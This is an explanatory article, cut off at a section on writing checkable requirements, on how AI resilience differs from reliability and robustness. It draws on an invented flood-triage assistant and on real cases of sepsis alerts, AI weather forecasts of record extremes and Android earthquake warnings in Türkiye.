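# Designing AI systems that stay dependable in a crisis: how resilience is specified, built and tested

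## What resilience means for an AI system, and how it differs from robustness

Resilience is an AI system's ability to keep essential services running through a disruption, reduce service safely when it must, and recover. A disruption is any event, inside or outside the system, that takes it out of the conditions it was built and tested for. Emergencies tend to bring several disruptions at once. In a flood, callers describe situations that were rare in the model's training data, phone masts and sensors fail, call volume multiplies, and the people who should catch the model's mistakes are tired.

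Ecologists gave "resilience" a technical meaning in the 1970s, and researchers who study accidents adopted the term in the 2000s. It now appears in AI standards and laws alongside two older engineering terms, reliability and robustness. Writers disagree on how the three terms relate, and the disagreement affects what manufacturers build and what testers measure.

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A river floods a county whose emergency call centre already uses an AI assistant. The assistant reads a live transcript of each call and places the caller in one of three urgency groups. Human dispatchers speak to the callers and send out crews, mostly in the order the assistant proposes.

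### The neighbouring terms

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly this definition, taken from an international standard, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework it is now revising. If the invented assistant runs through a year of ordinary weeks without a fault, it is reliable, but that shows little about how it will behave in the flood. Reliability figures also don't show whether failures are clustered. Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, observe that a radio link with 99% reliability loses at most one packet in a hundred, but those losses can still come in a long unbroken run. If a call centre takes 500,000 calls a year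 and mishandles 1% of them, most of those 5,000 failures could fall in one flood weekend.

Robustness is the ability to perform equally well across a range of conditions. For example, an assistant that ranks calls is robust if it ranks them just as well when the line is bad, when the caller has a strong regional accent and when three times as many calls as usual come in. Its tested range is the set of conditions in which its makers have shown that it meets its requirement.

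Machine-learning systems most often leave that range because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which produces different images even though the patients are the same. In the assistant's training calls, "I'm on the roof" came mostly from people who had trouble with a ladder, but in the flood it comes from people trapped by the water. A model can also cause such a shift through its own output. The paper mentions film recommendations that gradually change what viewers like. In the flood, callers could change their wording after neighbours tell them which words bring a boat.

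Brittleness is a sudden, steep fall in performance once conditions pass a limit, whereas graceful degradation is a planned, gradual loss of function. If the feed that supplies callers' locations goes down, a brittle assistant might treat the missing locations as a sign of prank calls and move every caller to the lowest group. An assistant that degrades gracefully would switch to a reduced mode, a simpler way of working. It would stop sorting calls into three groups but still flag those about breathing, bleeding or rising water indoors, and leave the rest in order of arrival.

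### Performance over time

Reliability and robustness are often given as single figures, but resilience has to be measured over time. It is usually shown as a performance curve, which plots performance before, during and after a disruption. In the invented flood, performance is the share of life-threatening calls that the assistant places in the top group. On a normal day this is 95%. The river tops its banks at 18:00, and the share falls steadily to 70% at 20:00 and stays there until 22:00. Then engineers restore the location feed, supervisors correct the sorting rules, and the share climbs steadily to 90% at 02:00.

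How far performance falls and how long it takes to recover are separate measures. If the county has set 80% as its minimum service level, the lowest performance acceptable during a disruption, the assistant is below it from 19:12 until midnight. If the county considers the service restored at 90%, the recovery time is eight hours, measured from the start of the disruption rather than from the low point. At 40 life-threatening calls an hour, the assistant misplaces 12 an hour at its worst, compared with 2 at its normal level.

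*Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) uses curves of this kind to separate reliability from resilience. If the same disruption happened many times, it would produce a slightly different curve each time. Reliability is the proportion of those curves that never drop below the intended level. Resilience is a property of each curve, which is resilient if it either stays above that level or drops below it and recovers. A system can be reliable without being resilient if it seldom fails but then stays down for days, or resilient without being reliable if it fails often but always recovers within a minute.

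A system's decline in performance should be timed separately from its recovery. A slow decline gives staff time to step in before performance reaches its lowest point, while a fast recovery depends on spare parts, saved copies and rehearsal. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) measure the two separately in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, which studies AI that advises power-grid operators.

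### From forests to control rooms

The technical sense of "resilience" comes from ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished resilience from stability. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is a measure of how much change a system can absorb and still persist. Constancy matters for a device designed for specific tasks in a narrow, predictable setting, where small departures need immediate correction, but persistence matters more for a system that keeps facing unexpected conditions.

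Holling's best-known case is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the fir forests of eastern Canada. There had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks the budworm is very rare, and fir crowds out spruce and birch. When mature fir stands coincide with several unusually dry years, the insects multiply faster than their predators can eat them and destroy the mature fir. Spruce and birch, which suffer less, then become more common, and young fir grows up among them. Judged by budworm numbers, this community is very unstable. Holling argued that the instability keeps all the species there, and that the forest is highly resilient because of it.

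He also described cases of the opposite kind, in which a system held steady for years until it reached a limit nobody had seen. A small crater lake in Italy kept the same low productivity while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia nearby, which slightly altered the flow of water, and the whole lake changed. On the Great Lakes, crews took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for long periods until the populations collapsed. When fishing eased, none showed signs of returning to its former numbers.

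Steady output is therefore poor evidence that a system is far from its limit, whether the system is a fishery or a machine that has worked well for years. Other parts of Holling's account fit machines less well. A forest can lose most of its mature fir and still count as resilient, but an emergency service that loses most of its callers cannot, so engineers need a minimum service level. Many engineers also now use "resilience" to mean a quick return to normal, which Holling called stability.

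David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, sorted the various meanings of "resilience" into four concepts in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015).

| Sense | Meaning | In the invented flood |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Return to the earlier state after a shock | The servers crash, engineers restart them, and sorting resumes as before |
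| Robustness | Performance holds against a wider range of disruptions | Call volume triples, as planners had expected, and the ranking stays as good |
| Graceful extensibility | The system stretches when a surprise pushes it to its boundary | Voice calls fail, and dispatchers and software staff open a text-message line within the hour |
| Sustained adaptability | The system keeps its ability to adapt as conditions change over the years | Three floods later, the centre still has the staff and authority to rework the assistant |

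Robustness covers only disruptions that somebody has thought of. Slides on the four senses from the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, restrict it to disruptions that are "well-modeled". Woods is more interested in disruptions outside that limit. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness and attributes collapse to what it calls saturation. Every response to trouble uses up some of a system's capacity to respond. As that capacity shrinks, output may still look normal, but the next demand can cause a sudden breakdown. Hospital emergency rooms hold off saturation by changing how they work as patients accumulate, up to the extreme of a mass-casualty event. Graceful extensibility brings in people, resources and priorities that the plan did not include, unlike graceful degradation, which gives up functions according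 to a plan.

A later essay, *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018), argues that resilience is something a system does, and that catching surprises is fundamentally a human capability, however much technology assists. Woods adds that tuning a system to expected conditions raises its average performance but also the proportion of its failures that are large. His evidence is mostly case studies from web operations, emergency medicine, space mission control and military history. They are good evidence that people regularly rescue plans that have stopped working, but weaker evidence about how much of this work software could take over, and the claim about human capability was a judgement on the automation of 2018. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the system to assess for resilience is the assistant together with its data feeds and the people around it, and that a study of the model alone will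 miss much of that system.

### Texts that disagree

In EU law, resilience to faults is part of robustness. *Article 15* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults and inconsistencies, then names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. *Recital 75* likewise describes technical robustness as a requirement consisting of resilience to faults and unexpected situations. A later paragraph of the article uses "resilient" for attacks, as part of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define robustness, a new term in EU legislation, and that it is unclear whether "technical robustness" in the recitals means the same as "robustness" in the article.

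Wang and colleagues instead treat robustness as one of four parts of resilience. The others are adaptability, survivability (returning from a degraded level that is still above the minimum) and recoverability (returning from below it). They distinguish robustness from adaptability by whether the system changes its own behaviour. When a base station fails, a robust network keeps working over its existing links, while an adaptable one reroutes the traffic. In the invented flood, the county needed recoverability because the share fell below the 80% minimum. The *System Resilience* entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, also lists robustness under resilience, alongside graceful degradation.

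Tjhay and colleagues define robustness as maintaining performance under perturbation, and resilience as preparing for, adapting to and rapidly recovering from it, with the emphasis on recovery. They use a separate set of measurements for each. Bennis and colleagues base the distinction on what designers know in advance. They use robustness to mean dealing with uncertainties that designers can describe, and resilience to mean designing on the assumption that others will arise. Even so, they call robustness a precursor to resilience, so their position is somewhere between Tjhay's and Wang's.

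NIST defines resilience in two ways. It first calls AI systems resilient if they can "withstand unexpected adverse events", or if they can maintain their functions and degrade safely and gracefully when necessary. In the next paragraph, it defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function" after such an event. An assistant that stops working for six hours and then recovers meets the second definition but not the first. NIST's definition of robustness overlaps with both, since it includes keeping harm low when a system operates in an unexpected setting.

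### What turns on the choice

Under these definitions, a county that writes "resilient" into a contract could receive quite different products, and the difference is clearest in testing. Machine-learning researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on ordinary data with accuracy on altered data, as Nolte and colleagues describe, and a small gap counts as a good result. This comparison doesn't measure recovery time, so an assistant can pass it even if nobody has ever shown how to restore the assistant after a failure. If the definition includes recovery, the tester has to break something and time the repair.

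The choice between robustness and resilience also affects how designers spend money. According to Bennis and colleagues, designers who aim at robustness buy spare capacity for the worst case they can describe, while those who aim at resilience spend on noticing unfamiliar conditions and reorganising the system when they appear. A network built to survive the loss of a given number of nodes may fail when it loses one more, and building for the loss of nearly all of them is impractical. Sometimes pursuing one aim undermines the other. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* mentions composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder.

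Suppose, using invented figures, that the county can afford only one of two designs, and that each flood lasts ten hours and brings 400 life-threatening calls. The first design has had extensive training on flood calls. It misplaces 7% of the calls, or 28, in a flood of the kind its makers foresaw. In an unforeseen kind of flood it misplaces 60%, or 240, and nobody notices until morning. The second design has had less training, but it has a fault detector, a reduced mode and a repair team that has practised. It misplaces 36 calls in the foreseen flood. In the unforeseen one it misplaces 30% for the first four hours and 10% for the other six, or 72 calls in total. The first design misplaces 8 fewer calls in each foreseen flood but 168 more in each unforeseen one, so it does better overall only if fewer than about one flood in 22 is unforeseen.

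A real county would not know that frequency, which is a problem for anyone relying on robustness alone. The detector has drawbacks too. Wang and colleagues warn that acting on a false alarm can waste resources and even lower normal performance. Most emergency services will want elements of both designs.

From here on, resilience keeps its broad meaning of maintaining essential service, reducing it safely and recovering, while robustness means only maintaining performance across a range of conditions. Robustness contributes to resilience, since a system that maintains its performance has nothing to recover from, but it is one of several contributors. Wang and colleagues use the terms in a similar way. The EU AI Act uses "robustness" in a wider sense, which suppliers should apply when reading the Act.

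### Trust and warranted reliance

During a flood, a dispatcher has to decide whether to follow an AI assistant's ranking. A tidy display or a long period without incident can raise the dispatcher's trust in the assistant, but trustworthiness is a property of the assistant in its setting. In a crisis, it means warranted reliance, where somebody has good evidence that the system does this job well enough under current conditions.

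NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: it is valid and reliable, meaning that it does the intended job and keeps doing it; safe; resilient and secure against attack; accountable and transparent; understandable to its users; protective of privacy; and fair. Validity and reliability form the base for the others, and NIST considers trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristics. It also wants accuracy figures to come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. A crisis can change those conditions so much that the test set no longer represents them. Suppose the invented assistant has sorted 10,000 calls in calm weather and got 95% of them right. Dispatchers have strong grounds to rely on it in ordinary conditions, but none of those calls came from a flood. They will probably trust it just as much during a flood, without evidence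 that it is as accurate there.

Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than their stakeholders realise, partly because capable staff quietly fill the gaps and others don't see the need for the extra capacity. In the invented call centre, a senior dispatcher may have been moving misplaced calls up the queue by hand for years. The monthly figures look good and managers credit the software, but on the night of the flood she has no time to correct the queue.

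Too little trust also does damage. Dispatchers who see one absurd ranking early in the evening may ignore the assistant until morning and sort several hundred callers unaided, even though many of those calls are still within its tested range. They need to know which calls its testing covers, because trusting it more or less on every call would not help them.

Resilience alone does not justify relying on a system either. *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience* (2016), a chapter in a guide from the International Risk Governance Center, points out that resilience is value-neutral and that a resilient regime can be good or bad for human welfare. If the invented assistant ranks callers with a foreign accent too low before, during and after the flood, the curve may show a quick and complete recovery to a level of service that was already failing those callers.

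## Choosing the disruptions to design for

Someone has to decide which disruptions the design will cover, because a system can't be built or tested for "a crisis" in general. One workable procedure is to list everything the system depends on, ask how each item could change or disappear, work out which losses would happen together, and rank the results by the harm they would do. The list needs the most care, because any dependency left off it will also be missing from every later step.

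### What the system depends on

The invented emergency-call assistant needs a fuller description before anyone can list its dependencies. On a normal day, the county's call centre takes 60 calls an hour, and the assistant flags (puts in the top group) 95% of the life-threatening ones, as before. In the flood used from here on, which is smaller than the one plotted earlier, the centre takes 240 calls an hour, of which 10%, or 24, are life-threatening. If the assistant still flagged 95% of these, it would miss 1.2 an hour.

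Software at the centre turns each caller's speech into text and sends it, with the caller's location, to a language model hosted by an outside company. The model assigns the call to an urgency group. Local rules then adjust that result, for example by raising the urgency of calls from care homes, before a dispatcher sees it.

Even this simple arrangement has ten dependencies: the phone network, the speech software, the location feed, the link to the host, the host, mains power, the recorded calls used to train the model, the local rules, the dispatchers, and the county's definition of "urgent". An inventory of equipment and contracts would probably leave out the recorded calls, the dispatchers and the definition, although a problem with any of them can make the service fail.

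*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, while the operators of power grids and communications networks increasingly rely on AI. A planner who treats the grid as a fixed outside supply could overlook a fault that affects both the grid and the AI system.

Designers can also swap one dependency for another. If the county ran the model on its own machines, it would no longer need the host or the link. But *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026), a review of AI that runs on local devices, notes that these devices are easier to overload because they have limited computing power, and that they often stand where people can tamper with them.

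### How each item can change or vanish

The most familiar problem is a change in the inputs. In the flood, some calls are about situations that were rare in the training data, and the speech software has to cope with wind and shouting, but the right urgency for any given call stays the same.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can change too, as it did for "I'm on the roof". "There's water in the cellar" usually means a burst pipe, but in the flood the message may come from somebody who can't get up the stairs. Such a change is hard to notice because the words look normal.

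Hospitals saw a change of this kind during the pandemic. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, across 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts between March 2020 and November 2022. Among patients with COVID-19-associated sepsis, mortality fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study to 14.9% in the last, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis held steady at 14.5%. A model trained on first-wave data to predict the risk of death would probably have greatly overestimated that risk for similar patients two years later.

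Sensor data can be missing or false. Software can detect the gap that missing data leaves, but a frozen location feed keeps supplying plausible positions that are an hour out of date. If the power, the network or the company hosting the model fails, this is easier to notice because the rankings stop.

A surge in demand can slow a system even when nothing has broken. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) analysed delivery records from MyShake, a phone app that passes on earthquake warnings on the US West Coast. Across 33 earthquakes, the typical delay grew with the number of people the app was alerting, though with a lot of scatter. Delays are therefore likely to be longest in large earthquakes near cities, which need the most alerts and where warnings matter most.

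An attacker can cause many of these disruptions on purpose and can choose the worst moment. Sen and Dasgupta note that an attacker can distort a model's outputs without tampering with the model, by inserting false sensor readings or replaying old ones.

Goals can also change while every component keeps working. On the night of the flood, the county may decide to send boats first to people who can't reach an upper floor. An assistant that still sorts by medical urgency is then using a priority the county has dropped.

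Staff may also use a tool for a job it wasn't designed for. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, describes a local emergency manager who used a chatbot to draw a graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring a jet of high winds to the Alabama coast. The manager published the graphic to draw attention to the risk, but it was wrong. Most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that many staff probably use it anyway. An inventory of approved software would miss this dependency.

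### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' account against the model's scores at 24 hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

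| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with alerts rose to 21%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer low-risk patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the earlier 953 alerts among the later 6,634 patients would make only 14%. Additional alerts account for the rest of the rise.

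Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their study doesn't show how many of the additional alerts were correct. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short, and that many hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infection.

The same thing could happen to the invented assistant without any loss of accuracy. Suppose that one call in 20 is life-threatening on a normal day and that the assistant wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would raise 5.7 flags an hour, half of them correct. In the flood, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct, but dispatchers would have 33.6 an hour to act on, about six times as many.

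Later work suggests that sepsis alerts leave staff little spare capacity for a surge. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the study's chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of the cases and raised six false alerts for every true one.

In 2020, COVID-19 broke the assumption that wards would keep roughly the same mix of patients and have enough nurses to answer the alerts. Although nobody could have named COVID-19 in 2018, a hospital could have listed "very ill patients fill the wards and planned surgery stops" and roughly estimated the effect by counting past alerts among only its sickest patients.

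### AI weather models and broken records

AI weather models learn from past weather, which raises the question of how well they forecast unprecedented weather. Two research groups published seemingly opposite answers in 2026.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It uses the cases in 2018 and 2020 in which the weather over land broke the record set between 1979 and 2017 for that place and calendar month. The AI models had trained on roughly the same period. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

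The AI models mostly had smaller errors than the physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues liken this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

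Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that much of the gap comes from how the models were compared. The three AI models each give a single value, and training them to reduce squared error pushes that value towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the odds behind a forecast are one in five for 40°C and four in five for 35°C. The single value will be 36°C. If the temperature reaches 40°C, the forecast is four degrees too low, even though those odds may have been right. The physics-based model instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can reach an extreme whether or not the real weather does.

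Zhang and colleagues had anticipated a related problem, that scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days favours models that forecast too many extremes. They therefore also counted false alarms and ran a second test on cases where the forecasts had predicted a record, and the physics-based model still did better. But these checks don't fully resolve Wessel and colleagues' objection, because they still compare an average with a single simulated outcome.

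Wessel and colleagues tested two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, that each produce dozens of forecasts at once so that users can estimate probabilities. They compared these with the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for land temperatures in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Three days ahead, WeatherNext2 also scored 24% better than the physics-based set at predicting the probability that a record would be broken.

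A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based forecasts' miss rate to 9–16%, about the same as the AI models'. But the corrected forecasts predicted too many records, and their probabilities were still worse than the AI models'.

These results depend partly on which dataset is used to identify records. The European Centre's operational analysis contains 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022 and its older ERA5 dataset contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. The two AI models no longer had a consistent lead when the forecasts were judged against ERA5. When they were judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models missed 50–52% of records, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based set.

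*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adds support from the single-value models. It used a statistical method to convert each model's output into probabilities before scoring it. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extreme pressure, temperature, wind and rain in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking levels.

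The better evidence now favours AI models that give probabilities for forecasting record heat. But Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable. They consider it an open question whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, and rain matters most to a county that plans for floods.

The two assumptions here are that future weather will stay within the range of the training data and that a single value from an AI model means the same as one from a physics-based model. Designers could have listed both. They know the training period, so they can count how often new weather falls outside the range of the training data. They also know what the training rewards, so they can work out that a single value from the model will understate extremes.

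### Android earthquake alerts in Türkiye

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones as seismometers. When a phone that is plugged in and lying still detects sudden shaking, it sends a signal and a rough location to a server. The server looks for an earthquake that would explain the pattern of signals and estimates its magnitude. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of warning. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for weak shaking. "Take Action", for moderate or stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone.

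At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye. Google's warning system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the energy by a factor of more than 20,000. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent only 469 Take Action alerts, although ten million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds to find safety. Half a million people got the quieter alert. Later that day the system underestimated a second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, and sent Take Action alerts to 8,158 phones. More than 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes.

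Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, gave Google's account of the system in the journal *Science*. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* and The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* report three causes of the failure:

- The algorithm used only ten seconds of data to estimate the magnitude, and a very large earthquake goes on growing for longer than that.
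- Noisy phones, some of which triggered late, muddied the picture.
- The Be Aware alerts made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors that were measuring the earthquake.

The window was short because every second of waiting for better data takes a second away from the warning (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*).

Google's engineers extended the window to 30 seconds, selected phones more strictly and stopped the vibration. They then replayed the first earthquake through the revised algorithm. The magnitude estimate started at 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds, which would have triggered ten million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The replay is weak evidence of how the algorithm will perform in the next earthquake, because the engineers chose the changes after studying this one.

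The system was tested again in April 2025, when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara. Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, report that it detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. They calculate that 90% of the people in the shaken area could have received at least the weaker kind of warning in time.

The stronger alert did much worse. About eight million people felt moderate or stronger shaking, but Take Action alerts could have reached only about 1% of them, and those alerts arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking. The magnitude estimate had stopped at 6.04, which made the alert area too small. Most of these people had already received the quieter alert, and the earthquake happened in the middle of the day. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night the quieter alert would have failed to wake most people.

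The part of the system that failed in 2023 used no machine learning, as far as the published descriptions show. Mousavi and colleagues describe an algorithm that detects sudden changes in acceleration, followed by a search for the earthquake that best fits them. The Decoder reports that the system relies on classic signal-processing rules and that Google is now adding AI forecasting models. Google still presents the alerts alongside its AI flood and cyclone models, for example in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026). The case is good evidence about automated warnings in a disaster, but not about how a learned model would have behaved.

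The designers had assumed that ten seconds of data were enough to size any earthquake and that the system's own alerts would not disturb its sensors. They could have listed both assumptions. Seismologists already expected fast methods to underestimate very large earthquakes. Marcou and colleagues replayed the 2023 recordings from Türkiye's seismic stations through EPIC, an algorithm in the US public warning system that uses at most four seconds of data from each station. Its magnitude estimate peaked at 6.7, which was too low, as expected, but much closer to the true value than 4.9. Relying on phones did not rule out useful warning either, since another phone network, Earthquake Network, gave people up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking in the same earthquake, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*.

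The effect of the vibrating alerts was harder to foresee, but a planner who asks how a system's output affects its inputs has a fair chance of finding it. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well", and did not publish the details for more than two years. Until then, other designers of phone-based warnings could not learn from the vibration fault.

### Which losses come together

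The invented assistant's ten dependencies can fail together in 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, which is too many to examine one by one. It is more practical to look for shared causes of failure by checking which dependencies are in the same place, use the same supplier, were trained on the same data or need the same people.

Suppose the location feed fails in 40% of floods and the link to the model's host fails in 20%. Both would fail in 8% of floods if the failures were independent, but in as many as 20% if both lines run through one telephone exchange beside the river. If both failed, dispatchers would have to sort calls without the model's help or the callers' locations.

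Shared training data can undermine a backup in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that their AI weather models tended to go wrong on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same historical data. A second AI model may therefore add less protection than expected, even if it comes from another company under a separate contract.

One disruption can also cause another. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights and caused driverless taxis to send a burst of requests for help. In the Marmara earthquake, Android's earthquake alert system underestimated an aftershock about two minutes after the main shock. Mousavi and colleagues think one reason may be that people were handling their phones after the first alert. Turning off the phones' vibration can't prevent that.

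### Ranking by harm

For the invented assistant, a simple measure of harm is the number of life-threatening calls it misses beyond its normal 5%. With 24 such calls an hour, the extra misses equal 24 × (95% − share flagged) × hours until somebody corrects the problem. Multiplying this by the chance that the disruption occurs in a given flood gives the expected number of extra misses per flood. All the numbers in the table are invented.

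| Disruption | What happens in the flood | Share flagged | Hours | Extra misses if it happens | Chance per flood | Expected extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Callers describe situations that were rare in the training calls | 80% | 10 | 36.0 | 90% | 32.4 |
| Surge in demand | The software keeps up with 192 calls an hour, and a fifth of calls go unranked | 76% | 5 | 22.8 | 80% | 18.2 |
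| Changed relation | "Water in the cellar" now often means a trapped person | 85% | 10 | 24.0 | 50% | 12.0 |
| Missing sensor data | The location feed stops, and the software treats callers without a position as hoaxes | 70% | 4 | 24.0 | 40% | 9.6 |
| Lost power, network or provider | Rankings stop, and dispatchers pick out urgent calls unaided | 75% | 6 | 28.8 | 20% | 5.8 |
| Changed goal | Boats must go first to people who can't reach an upper floor | 60% | 2 | 16.8 | 30% | 5.0 |
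| Attack | Somebody feeds false positions into the location feed | 65% | 3 | 21.6 | 2% | 0.4 |

The disruptions rank differently in the two harm columns. Losing the host is the second-worst event when it happens but fifth by expected harm. The probabilities are usually the least certain numbers in such a table, so a county should look at both columns before it drops a row. It should be especially careful about dropping attacks, because a low rate in the past is weak evidence of what somebody will do once they have a reason to strike during a flood.

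How long a disruption lasts matters as much as how severe it is. Changed inputs reduce the share flagged less than most other disruptions do, but they rank first because nobody notices them for ten hours. If supervisors corrected the problem after two hours, the expected figure would fall from 32.4 to 6.5, and changed inputs would drop to fourth place. Earlier detection may help this county more than a better model would.

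The rows can't simply be added up, since two disruptions may cause the assistant to miss the same call. A county that finds a likely combination, such as the shared telephone exchange, should give it a row of its own.

### Surprises that nobody lists

A serious objection to listing disruptions is that the worst surprises are the ones planners fail to list. Woods's warning about tuning a system to expected conditions reflects a similar concern. A long table might even do harm if managers take it as proof that they have thought of everything.

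The usual reply is that designers can plan for the loss of a function without knowing the cause. Floodwater, a digger, an attacker or an unpaid bill can cut off the location feed, and each time the dispatchers need another way to find callers. The possible causes are endless, but a given system has few enough functions that planners can ask what happens if each one stops, runs late, or gives a wrong answer that looks right.

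The pandemic case supports this reply. A hospital could prepare for sepsis alerts that staff could no longer use without foreseeing a new virus. It needed a way to switch the alerts off quickly and another way to monitor patients. Wong and colleagues conclude that health systems which use AI in care have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable such alerts rapidly.

The results of the earthquake replays are more mixed. Marcou and colleagues tested what would happen if the warning system kept its low magnitude estimate but alerted people at a lower level of expected shaking. With the lower thresholds, nearly everyone who felt very strong shaking got an alert, and the badly hit city of Antakya got about 35 seconds of warning. With the highest threshold, 52% of people at that level of shaking got no alert, and Antakya got none. A designer who assumed only that the estimate would be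 too low, without knowing why, could have chosen a lower threshold and accepted more alerts for people who feel little or no shaking.

That precaution works when the estimate is off by one magnitude unit, but Google's was off by about three. Neowin reports that even Google's quieter alerts went no further than 64 km. Designers who plan for a lost function still have to guess how bad the loss will be.

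The reply is weakest when nobody can see that a function has been lost. Everyone at the call centre knows when the model's host disconnects, but a call in the wrong urgency group looks like any other call, just as an estimate of 4.9 looked like an ordinary result for a moderate earthquake. In such cases a fallback is useless until something prompts people to use it. The reply also handles changed goals badly, because no function is missing. The cause still matters for repair, too. Engineers can restart a crashed server and expect it to stay up, but if an attacker crashed it, they have to shut the attacker out first.

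Listing both functions and causes is therefore worthwhile, but the functions should come first because that list is shorter and covers causes nobody has imagined. Neither list will cover every event, so the county also needs spare capacity with no assigned purpose, such as a few experienced dispatchers who have no duties under the flood plan and have the authority to overrule the assistant.

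## Writing a requirement that can be checked

A ranked list of disruptions shows a county where to spend its effort. To build the system, a supplier also needs requirements, which state what the system must do when a given disruption strikes. Each requirement should be precise enough that the county's tester and the supplier's tester reach the same verdict on whether the system meets it. "The assistant shall be resilient to flooding" is too vague, because each side can interpret it differently.

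### What the official texts ask for

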